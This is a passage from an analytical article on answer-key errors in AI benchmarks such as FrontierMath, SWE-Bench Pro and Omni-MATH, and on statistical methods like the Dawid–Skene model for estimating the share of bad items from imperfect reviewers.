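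The test's makers have since released cleaned versions of their own. HLE-Diamond, released in 2026, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that its scores on this version are not directly comparable with its earlier HLE scores. Those came from 2,158 text-only questions, whereas 272 of the new questions have images. HLE-Rolling is a continually corrected copy of the full test. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement for when models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" of the original, meaning the answer-key ceiling. The makers also replaced some easy questions in HLE-Rolling with harder ones. The corrections raise scores and the harder questions lower them, so a trend line from the old version to the new one mixes both effects with any real progress.

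### Olympiad problems and a faulty judge

Omni-MATH has 4,428 problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests, and models answer in free form. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had a PhD-level mathematician read the whole set twice to check whether each problem could be solved and whether an automatic grader could verify the answer. They edited 647 problems (14.6%) and called the revised set Omni-MATH-2.

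The 14.6% includes problems that needed only a formatting repair, so it is not an error rate. A narrower group of 247 problems (5.6%) was unsuited to grading against a single exact answer. Of these, 115 require a proof, 61 depend on an image, 54 require an estimate, and 25 cannot be repaired, such as duplicates and empty entries. Some problems belong to more than one group. One problem requires the perimeter of a missing figure. GPT-5 replied that the figure was needed, and the grader marked this wrong because the answer key lists 23. On an estimation problem, GPT-5 gave an answer worth 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rules but received a score of zero.

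The mathematician did not systematically check the reference answers, so 5.6% is not a full count either. Ballon and colleagues found some wrong answers only when they compared two graders on the 4,181 remaining problems: Omni-Judge, the language model that the benchmark's creators supplied for grading, and GPT-5 mini. The graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and found 14 dataset errors, of which 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 were badly posed problems. At that rate, the 338 disagreements would include about 47 bad items that remained after two readings, or 1.1% of the supposedly clean set.

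In the remaining cases, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it treated equal expressions as different, in one case two forms of the same fraction. Scaled up to all 338 disagreements, this means it misgraded roughly 280 of GPT-5's answers, nearly 7% of the total. Yet GPT-5's overall accuracy was almost the same under both graders, so the mistakes in its favour must have largely cancelled those against it.

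Omni-Judge scored three of the five models tested 2.5 to 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems, and 6.7 to 12 points lower on the hardest. When GPT-5 mini did the grading, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place. A weak grader may accept one model's phrasing of an answer and reject another's, whereas a wrong key is the same for every model. A single percentage of bad items for the whole test therefore can't describe these grading errors, which are also larger on the hardest problems, the ones that still separate strong models.

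Even a more reliable grader can reject a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are others, such as m = 9 and n = 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 gave the complete solution. As a grader, GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the reference as correct and marked the solution wrong, while Omni-Judge, a less reliable grader, marked it correct.

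### Software tasks and their hidden tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 after removing those with flawed tests or descriptions. In 2026, OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and still found flaws in 82. In 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that the description does not specify. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description never mentions, and the other 7 have various faults.

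One of the 26 comes from a code change that fixed three reported bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the hidden tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug described and still failed the tests. Three people had reviewed each task without catching all such cases, which suggests that reviewers who see the description and the tests together easily overlook what a solver couldn't know.

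OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It has 731 public tasks, and the best pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, AI agents with access to each task's code repository ran the tests and studied how models had failed. After several passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged it themselves before seeing the automatic analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

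The other 445 tasks got no deeper review, so neither count includes defects that the filter missed. If 5% of those tasks are broken, the share of bad items rises by about 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

A model had already scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so having 30% broken tasks doesn't cap scores at 70%. Even if the model solved every valid task, it must also have passed many broken ones. By the score formula, the smallest possible m, the share of broken tasks passed, is (0.803 − 0.70)/0.30, or 34%. The next table repeats the calculation for each count.

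| Source of the count | Broken tasks | Ceiling if models pass none of them | Broken tasks that the best model must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted review | 200 | 72.6% | at least 56 (28%) |
| OpenAI's estimate of 30% | 219 | 70% | at least 75 (34%) |
| Engineers | 249 | 65.9% | at least 105 (42%) |

Lax tests, which pass incomplete solutions, account for part of this. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the best model passed all 69, it must also have passed 36 of the other 180 tasks that the engineers considered broken. By the agents' figures, lax tests account for at most 30 of the 56 passes, which leaves at least 26 unexplained.

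A model can pass the other broken tasks in the same ways as on SWE-bench Verified, by guessing a name that the tests require or remembering the published fix. It may also infer a missing requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code. OpenAI had found fewer and weaker signs of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model it probed could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

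Some of the tasks may also not be broken. The agents could explore the repository, which often clarifies an unclear description, while the engineers based their first judgement on the description, the tests and the reference solution. This may be one reason the engineers judged 49 more tasks to be broken than the agents did. A model attempting the task can explore the repository too, so the agents' standard is probably closer to what a model can be expected to solve.

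### How the choice of items biases ε

The effect of audit design is easiest to see on an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 of which are bad (ε = 10%). Sixty of the bad items are graded too strictly, so right answers are marked wrong, and 40 are graded too laxly, so wrong answers are marked right. The reviewers make no mistakes. One team checks a random sample of 200 items. A second team checks 120 items flagged by a filter, which catches 48 of the 60 strict items but only 10 of the 40 lax ones. A third team checks the items that a particular model fails, which are the 60 strict items and 90 valid but hard ones. A year later, the third team repeats its audit with a better model, which fails only 20 valid items.

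| Items checked | Number checked | Bad items found | Share of checked items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 200 | about 20 | 10% | not counted directly |
| Flagged by a filter | 120 | 58 | 48% | 5.8% |
| Failed by this year's model | 150 | 60 | 40% | 6.0% |
| Failed by next year's model | 80 | 60 | 75% | 6.0% |

Only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of ε. Averaged over many samples, its result would equal the error rate the reviewers would have found by checking every question. The MMLU audit has this design, apart from the weighting by subject. With 5,700 questions, its sampling error is only about 0.3 points, so mistakes and disagreements among the reviewers matter more than sampling error.

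An audit of flagged items, such as the one of SWE-Bench Pro, gives a minimum for ε, provided the reviewers don't mark valid items as broken. Auditors can estimate ε itself by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged items. Suppose OpenAI had given 60 randomly chosen tasks from the 445 unflagged ones the same deep review. If none were broken, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 445 were broken, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size, and that ε would rise by no more than about 3 points. If 6 were broken, the best estimate of ε would rise from 30% to about 36%.

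When auditors look only at failures, they miss every item with lax grading that the model passed. The 59.4% from the SWE-bench Verified audit is the share of flawed tasks among those that were hard for o3. If the reviewers were right, the same count means that at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed. The share of flawed items among failures also rises as models improve, as the last row of the table shows. Such an audit is still useful for interpreting the remaining failures. Pooling the failures of several models, as Vendrow and colleagues did, catches more flawed items than using a single model.

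Checking every item avoids the problem of selection and is practical for small tests. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a panel of scientists could check them all. None of the audits described here covers it, so a ceiling of 94%, for example, would be an assumption. Even a complete review can leave questions unresolved. Zhai and colleagues reviewed every question in Humanity's Last Exam and could not reach a verdict on 28% of them.

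## FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that no leading model could solve more than 2% of them. The original version grew to 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch published 12 problems as samples and scores models on the remaining 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

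FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. A model will therefore rarely pass an item with a wrong key unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author. This means m, the hit rate on these items, should be close to zero.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

By October 2025, the best single-run score on Tiers 1–3 was 29%. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and counted how many it solved at least once, to see which problems the next generation of models might soon solve reliably.

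| Number of runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gain shrank by about one point with each doubling. If that pattern continued, the next doubling would add half a point and later ones nothing, so Epoch AI expected the curve to level off below 50%.

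The expected share of problems solved at least once in N runs is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

where n is the number of problems and pᵢ is the chance of passing problem i in one run. A problem with pᵢ = 0 stays unsolved however large N becomes, whether it is too hard for the model or has a wrong key, so repeated runs can't tell the two apart.

As a check, the researcher drew ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 could solve with more tries, but not small chances of success. In an example from the same article, a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, so it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If all ten problems had been this hard for GPT-5, all 1,000 attempts would still have failed 38% of the time.

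Epoch AI then pooled these results with 95 other runs by models from several developers. Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Most of the 165 were solved in more than one of the six groups of runs, and the 32 GPT-5 runs added only one problem that no other group had solved. Epoch AI took this overlap as a sign that the models had similar skills, but wrong answer keys would also cause models from different companies to fail the same problems.

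Epoch acknowledged that its estimate of the final limit was a guess. More runs of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, might add 7 points, and more runs of the other models another 6, for a cap of 70%. If 10% of the problems had errors, about 20% of FrontierMath was beyond the reach of the models of that time. The 10% allowance seemed cautious, because the original estimate had been 7% and Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

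### Version 2

Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the counts.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
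| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Unchanged | 172 (57%) | 31 (62%) | 203 (58%) |

The changes affected 42% of all problems. The bad-item share ε may have been lower, since some corrections may have fixed faults that never caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. The "fatal" third is probably closer to ε, although that count was made before the human review.

If models could eventually solve 70% of the problems and another 33% to 43% were bad, the sum from October 2025 would exceed 100%. Either the 70% cap was too high or the models were passing bad problems. Epoch AI had also projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. To reach that score on version 1, a model would have had to pass at least 31 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed.

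### Out of ability or out of valid problems?

By October 2025, models had solved 165 of 290 Tiers 1–3 problems (56.9%) at least once, almost the same share as the 172 of 300 (57.3%) that Epoch left unchanged in June 2026. The models may therefore have solved nearly every valid problem, with the plateau coming largely from errors in the answer key. The similar shares don't prove this, because the two groups may contain different problems.

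Epoch has the records to settle the matter by counting how many of the solved problems and how many of the unsolved ones were changed. The next table shows two possible results for the 290 private problems, assuming that 4 of the 123 corrections were to public samples.

| | Unchanged, if errors explain the whole plateau | Changed, if errors explain the whole plateau | Unchanged, if there is no connection | Changed, if there is no connection |
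|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by October 2025 | 165 | 0 | 94 | 71 |
| Never solved | 1 | 124 | 72 | 53 |

The models of October 2025 had missed only one valid problem if errors explain the whole plateau, but 72 if errors had no connection to it. Both versions of the table have the same totals.

The lack of any connection is hard to believe, because models would have had to match the old key on 71 problems that Epoch went on to change. With answers this hard to guess, that could happen only if most of the 71 changes were minor or if the models had learnt the wrong answers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. In Tier 4 it solved 25% and 55%,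 respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that the model memorised the keys.

About a third of the 290 problems, or 97, had fatal errors. As a rough middle estimate, if models had solved none of those, 28 of the 125 unsolved problems were valid, or about 10% of the set. The allowance of 10% bad items had implied that 33% of the set was valid but unsolved. If models had solved none of the problems with fatal errors, about eight of the ten problems that GPT-5 attempted 100 more times had such errors.

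Real difficulty, as well as answer-key errors, had kept Tier 4 problems unsolved. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved 13 of its 48 private problems before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026 and 17 after it. By GPT-5.4's release the count was 20. *AI co-mathematician* (May 2026) describes a system of agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that solved 23 problems. Three of these had not been solved before, and the system missed two that other models had solved, which brings the total to 25. So models solved at least 12 new problems within about four months, and repaired items can account for at most two of them. The total was still below the 29 to 31 private problems that Epoch would leave unchanged, so answer-key errors had not yet capped progress on Tier 4.

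### Scores and rankings

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed version 1 scores for six models seven weeks before the correction. If no model got credit for a problem that was later changed, dividing each model's score by the share of problems left unchanged gives its accuracy on those unchanged problems.

| Model | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Tiers 1–3, unchanged problems (calculated) | Tier 4, version 1 | Tier 4, unchanged problems (calculated) |
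|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 91% | 39.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | 90% | 35.4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.0% | 87% | 38.0% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.6% | 83% | 27.1% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% | 76% | 22.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 64% | 16.7% | 27% |

The calculated figures are upper estimates, because they would be lower if a model had passed any of the changed problems. They are also rough predictions of scores on version 2, provided the repaired problems are about as hard as the rest. A model that appeared to have solved half of Tiers 1–3 may have solved nine-tenths of the valid problems.

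GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73% with the correction. The 35% matches OpenAI's figure and equals 17 of 48 problems, while 73% of the 41 private problems in version 2 would be 30. The correction alone can't explain that rise. Even if all 17 passes were on unchanged problems and the model then solved all 12 repaired ones, it would have solved only 29, or 71%. The correction alone would probably have raised the score to somewhere near 57%. If the 73% is accurate, chance or different test conditions may explain the rest. The standard error of a 35% score on 48 problems is about 7 points, and GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% to 29% when Epoch AI let it generate ten times as much text.

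The order of the models should have changed much less than their scores. When m is zero, bad items add nothing to any model's score, so the version 1 ranking depends only on valid problems. The gaps between models do widen, and in the table GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Tiers 1–3 grows from 15 points to about 26. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a smaller repair in January 2026, which fixed one faulty grader and one faulty problem statement and gave GPT-5.2 Pro credit for two problems. That model led with 15 problems against 9 for the previous best, and would have led without the credits. Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. In the January results reported by The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2's "xhigh" setting by 19% to 17%, a gap of one problem.

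The old scores are still in use. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) was updated in August 2026 but uses Epoch data accessed on 11 June, the day before the correction. Adding version 2 scores to such a series will produce a sudden apparent jump in mathematical ability, partly caused by the change of answer key.

The corrected Tier 4 soon reached its difficulty ceiling. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an online table of results, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from an evaluation Epoch ran in September 2026. Because the answers are hard to guess, a perfect score is good evidence that few wrong keys remain, though the evidence would be weaker if the AI-assisted review had replaced some keys with the answers that models tend to give.

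Epoch's next benchmark has no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ask models to prove or disprove 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. In the first evaluation of five models, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. An item can still be bad if its formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements into Lean, and Epoch AI warned that errors may remain and was looking for more expert reviewers.

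### Why the early error estimates were so low

The 2% figure counted only errors that someone had already noticed. In October 2025 models failed most FrontierMath problems in any given run, so one more failure gave nobody a reason to doubt the answer key. Failures usually had a plausible mathematical explanation. In January 2026 the person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem suggested that models got it wrong because they relied on a natural assumption without trying to prove it. He may well be right, but the failures would have looked much the same if the key had been wrong.

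Keeping the problems private also limited how many people could find mistakes. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and that Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share them. Outsiders therefore couldn't check them the way FutureHouse had checked Humanity's Last Exam. Errors can persist in published problems too. One of the public samples had an error in its statement until January 2026, and several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

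Stronger models made errors easier to find. The evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro revealed the two Tier 4 errors that Epoch fixed in January 2026. When a model can solve most of the valid problems, a mismatch between its answer and the answer key becomes a reason to recheck the key. Four months after those fixes, an AI-assisted review flagged a third of the benchmark's problems.

The estimate in the 2024 announcement needs a different explanation, because it came from second reviews of a random subsample. Besiroglu and colleagues reported errors in about 1 in 20 of those problems. Random selection avoids the bias of checking only failures, so the most likely explanation is that the reviewers missed most of the errors. The problems were hard even for eminent mathematicians such as Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers, who said the ones he saw were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them. A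 reviewer who can't spend days solving a problem independently probably has to follow the author's solution, and can easily accept a mistaken step in it.

If a third of the problems were bad and second reviewers flagged 5%, their sensitivity (the chance that a reviewer flags a bad problem) was about 15%. If they flagged 7%, which Epoch later gave as its original estimate, their sensitivity was about 21%. These figures are approximate, because the benchmark grew after 2024 and the later review may have counted different faults as errors. But at 15% sensitivity, reviewers would have reported an error rate of about 5% even if they had checked every problem.

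## Estimating the share of bad items from imperfect reviewers

Reviewers raise some flags by mistake and miss some real faults. Two numbers describe a reviewer: the sensitivity a, which is the chance of flagging a bad item, and the specificity b, which is the chance of passing a valid one. The share of items that the reviewer flags is then

f = εa + (1 − ε)(1 − b)

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of bad items (a) and passes 95% of valid ones (b). If 10% of a benchmark's items are bad, the reviewer flags 12.5% of all items (8% that are bad and 4.5% that are valid). If only 2% are bad, the reviewer flags 6.5%, more than three times the true share, because there are so many valid items that those flagged by mistake outnumber the bad items caught. FrontierMath's second reviewers, by contrast, flagged far too few problems.

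Someone who knows a and b can solve the equation for ε:

ε = (f + b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

For the first benchmark this gives (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75, or 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, as *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains. But benchmark auditors seldom know a or b, because measuring them requires items whose true status is known.

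### Expert agreement as a false ceiling

The rate at which experts agree with the answer key can understate the accuracy ceiling, because experts make mistakes too. For GPQA, experts answered one another's questions. On the full pool, before any filtering, these validators gave the keyed answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the validator later acknowledged a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%. In an early argument, 74% was the accuracy ceiling for this pool, on the grounds that up to 26% of the questions might contain mistakes and a model that scored higher would mainly be getting better at predicting the question writers' errors.

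Leading models have since scored far above 74% on GPQA. This doesn't refute the figure of 26% directly, because developers mostly report scores on the filtered Diamond subset, for which the same argument allowed a ceiling anywhere between 74% and 100%. The trouble is in the step from agreement to ceiling. If q is the chance that an expert answers a valid question correctly, and r the chance that an expert gives the keyed answer to a bad one, the agreement rate is

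A = (1 − ε)q + εr

If q = 100% and r = 0, an agreement of 74% means that 26% of the questions are bad. If q = 80% and r = 10%, the share is 8.6%. If experts could answer only 74% of the valid questions, there might be no bad ones. GPQA's questions are hard enough that experts can get them wrong without noticing, and the correction from 65% to 74% accounted only for the mistakes they noticed.

The value of r isn't zero either. One physics question had faulty wording and a mathematical error, but a physicist could still identify the keyed option as the intended one from the properties a correct answer must have, and an AI model can do the same.

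The filter for the Diamond subset kept a question if both validators gave the keyed answer, or if one did and the other had clearly made a mistake. How well such a filter works depends on whether the validators err independently. Suppose 20% of a pool is bad, each validator answers 90% of the valid questions correctly, and the filter requires both to match the key. If each validator matches the key on 20% of the bad questions, independently of the other, only 1.2% of the surviving questions are bad. If each matches it on 60%, because many experts share the question writers' misconceptions, 10% of the surviving questions are bad.

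*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* notes, citing earlier simulations, that agreement between people isn't an upper limit on a model's score on simpler tasks either. Two people who each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly, with independent errors, agree on 68% of them. A perfect model would agree with each of them 80% of the time, and with the majority of three such people 89.6% of the time.

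Walter and Irwig point out that Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on how common the condition is. For two reviewers who each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, kappa is 0.18 if 2% of the items are bad, 0.46 if 10% are, and 0.58 if half are. A low kappa may therefore mean that the reviewers are careless, or only that the benchmark has few bad items.

### The Dawid–Skene model

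Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the truth. They had medical records in mind, and one of their examples uses five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Applied to an audit, their method is a latent-class model in which each item is either bad or valid, but nobody observes which. The pattern of flags gives evidence about both the items and the reviewers. For example, a reviewer who often flags items that everyone else passes probably raises many false alarms.

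Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer j flags item i and 0 otherwise, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be that reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The probability of item i's flags is Bᵢ if the item is bad and Vᵢ if it is valid:

Bᵢ = Πⱼ aⱼ^(xᵢⱼ) × (1 − aⱼ)^(1 − xᵢⱼ)

Vᵢ = Πⱼ (1 − bⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ) × bⱼ^(1 − xᵢⱼ)

The likelihood of the whole audit is the product over all items:

L = Πᵢ [εBᵢ + (1 − ε)Vᵢ]

Multiplying the reviewers' probabilities is valid only if their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an item is bad, knowing one reviewer's verdict doesn't help us predict another's.

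The fitting algorithm, known as expectation–maximisation or EM, looks for the values of ε, aⱼ and bⱼ that make L as large as possible. It alternates between two steps. The expectation step takes the current values and calculates the probability that each item is bad:

qᵢ = εBᵢ / [εBᵢ + (1 − ε)Vᵢ]

The maximisation step then treats each item as a fraction qᵢ of a bad item and a fraction 1 − qᵢ of a valid one, and recounts:

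ε = Σqᵢ/n

aⱼ = Σqᵢxᵢⱼ / Σqᵢ

bⱼ = Σ(1 − qᵢ)(1 − xᵢⱼ) / Σ(1 − qᵢ)

The algorithm feeds the new values back into the expectation step and repeats the cycle until the values stop changing. The likelihood never falls from one cycle to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so analysts usually try several starting points.

If three independent reviewers, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, check 1,000 items of which 100 are bad, the expected results are as follows.

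| Flags | Items | Of which bad | Probability that such an item is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 772.4 | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| One | 131.4 | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| Two | 44.8 | 38.4 | 0.86 |
| Three | 51.3 | 51.2 | 0.998 |

Simple counting rules give very different estimates on these data. Each reviewer flags 12.5% of the items. At least one of the three flags 22.8%, a majority flags 9.6%, and all three flag 5.1%. The majority comes close to the true 10% by luck, because the 10 or so bad items it misses nearly cancel the 6 or 7 valid items it flags. If the reviewers' sensitivity were 60%, the majority would flag only 7.1%. Hanada and Futami (2026) make the general point in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that neither majority voting nor a larger sample of items necessarily removes this kind of bias.

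The majority verdict is a good starting point for the algorithm. It implies that ε is 9.6%, the sensitivity 84% and the specificity 95.2%. One round of the two steps changes these to 9.5%, 82% and 94.8%, and after three rounds they are 9.7%, 81% and 94.9%. The estimates then move slowly towards the true values of 10%, 80% and 95%, consistent with Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

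Some published versions of the expectation step omit the class shares, ε and 1 − ε. One is in *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining the verdicts of language models. Omitting the shares assumes that the two classes are equally common, which isn't true in an audit. In the example, an item with one flag would get a 0.41 probability of being bad instead of 0.07, and the probabilities would add up to 15.7% bad items even if the reviewers' error rates were exactly right. The formula in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) includes the class shares.

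### Why two reviewers are not enough

With R reviewers there are 2R + 1 unknowns, a sensitivity and a specificity for each reviewer plus ε. The flags can form 2ᴿ patterns, and because the pattern frequencies add up to 1, only 2ᴿ − 1 of the frequencies are independent. Two reviewers therefore give three independent frequencies for five unknowns, which is too few, while three reviewers give seven for seven, which is just enough provided that none of the three flags items at random. The original audit behind SWE-bench Verified had three engineers per task, the minimum number needed.

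Two reviewers provide far too little information to determine the share of bad items. Two reviewers like those in the example would both flag about 66 of the 1,000 items, would each flag another 59 alone, and would both pass 816. Several explanations fit these counts perfectly, including the three below.

| Bad-item share | Sensitivity of both reviewers | Specificity of both reviewers |
|---|---|---|
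| 6.2% | 100% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 80% | 95% |
| 23.6% | 53% | 100% |

Any value of ε between 6.2% and 23.6% fits equally well. Checking more items would give more precise estimates of the four counts but would not help to choose between the explanations.

Researchers with two reviewers therefore have to bring in outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran the Dawid–Skene algorithm on labels from only two language models, with starting values taken from 400 human labels and prior assumptions that favoured accurate labellers. Starting values alone add no evidence, though. When many solutions fit equally well, the algorithm stops at one near them, so the result depends heavily on the human labels and the priors.

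Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two reviewers can also suffice if the items fall into two groups with different shares of bad items and each reviewer has the same error rates in both groups. The data then provide six independent proportions, three from each group, to estimate six unknowns (four error rates and two shares).

Suppose the groups contain 500 items each. In the first, each reviewer flags 17% of the items and both flag the same 10.45%. In the second, each flags 8% and both flag 2.8%. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the unknown shares of bad items, and let J stand for a + b − 1. A reviewer's flag rate differs between the groups by J(μ₁ − μ₂), here 9 percentage points. Within a group, the share that both reviewers flag exceeds the product of their flag rates by J₁J₂μ(1 − μ), which is 0.0756 in the first group and 0.0216 in the second. Dividing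 these excesses by 0.09 × 0.09 eliminates J₁ and J₂:

μ₁(1 − μ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₂)² = 0.0756/0.0081 = 9.33

μ₂(1 − μ₂)/(μ₁ − μ₂)² = 0.0216/0.0081 = 2.67

One solution is 16% and 4%, which averages to the true 10%. The other is 84% and 96%, which swaps "bad" and "valid", so the reviewers flag valid items more often than bad ones. The fit with three reviewers also has a swapped solution. Analysts discard the swapped solution by assuming that reviewers do better than chance.

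Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In a separate study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

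If a benchmark auditor groups items by whether strong models usually pass or fail them, the assumption that each reviewer is equally accurate on both groups is doubtful, because the items that models fail are often harder for reviewers to judge too. Grouping items by source may be safer, if the share of bad items differs enough between sources.

### From ε to an interval for the ceiling

If the 1,000 items in the main example are a random sample from a much larger benchmark, the standard error of the estimated ε is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.9 for reviewers who never err. The 95% interval for ε is 7.6% to 12.4%. If m (the hit rate on bad items) is zero, the answer-key ceiling lies between 87.6% and 92.4%. With 200 items instead of 1,000, the interval for the ceiling widens to 84.7–95.3%. If the 1,000 items are the entire benchmark, selecting items adds no sampling error, and the standard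 error falls to about 0.7 points.

Uncertainty about m adds to the uncertainty about the ceiling. If m could be anything from 0 to 0.5, the ceiling for the 1,000 sampled items could be anywhere from 87.6% to 96.2%. An auditor can narrow this range by checking how often AI models pass the items that all three reviewers flagged. Nearly all of these items are bad, but blatant faults may be over-represented among them.

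Estimates from real reviewers can have wider intervals. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently checked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three saw it in 2.0% of the men, a majority in 4.5%, and at least one in 10.6%. The latent-class estimate was 5.4%, with a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%. The interval is wide because the radiologists' estimated sensitivities were only 64–77%. If the X-rays were benchmark items and m were zero, the interval for the ceiling would be about 90% to 99%, even with more than 5,000 judgements.

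The share of bad items is nearly impossible to estimate when reviewers miss most faults. Suppose a third of FrontierMath's 350 problems were bad and three independent reviewers checked them all. If each had a sensitivity of 15%, like FrontierMath's second reviewers, and raised no false alarms, about 38 problems would get one flag, 7 would get two and probably none would get three. With so few overlaps, the algorithm couldn't reliably show that all three reviewers had missed many of the bad problems.

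### Shared blind spots and uneven difficulty

A larger audit reduces sampling error but not the errors that reviewers share. Suppose all three reviewers treat the same 30 of the 100 bad items exactly like valid items, perhaps because they learnt from textbooks with the same mistake. The flags then follow the same pattern as on a benchmark with 70 bad items. The estimated ε is 7% and the estimated sensitivity is still 80%, although the reviewers catch only 57.5% of the bad items. With m at zero, the estimated ceiling is 93%, which is 3 points too high. Adding reviewers with the same blind spot would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

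The AI models under test may share the blind spot. If they do, they will match the wrong key on those 30 items, so their scores can still reach 93%, but 3 of those points would be undeserved.

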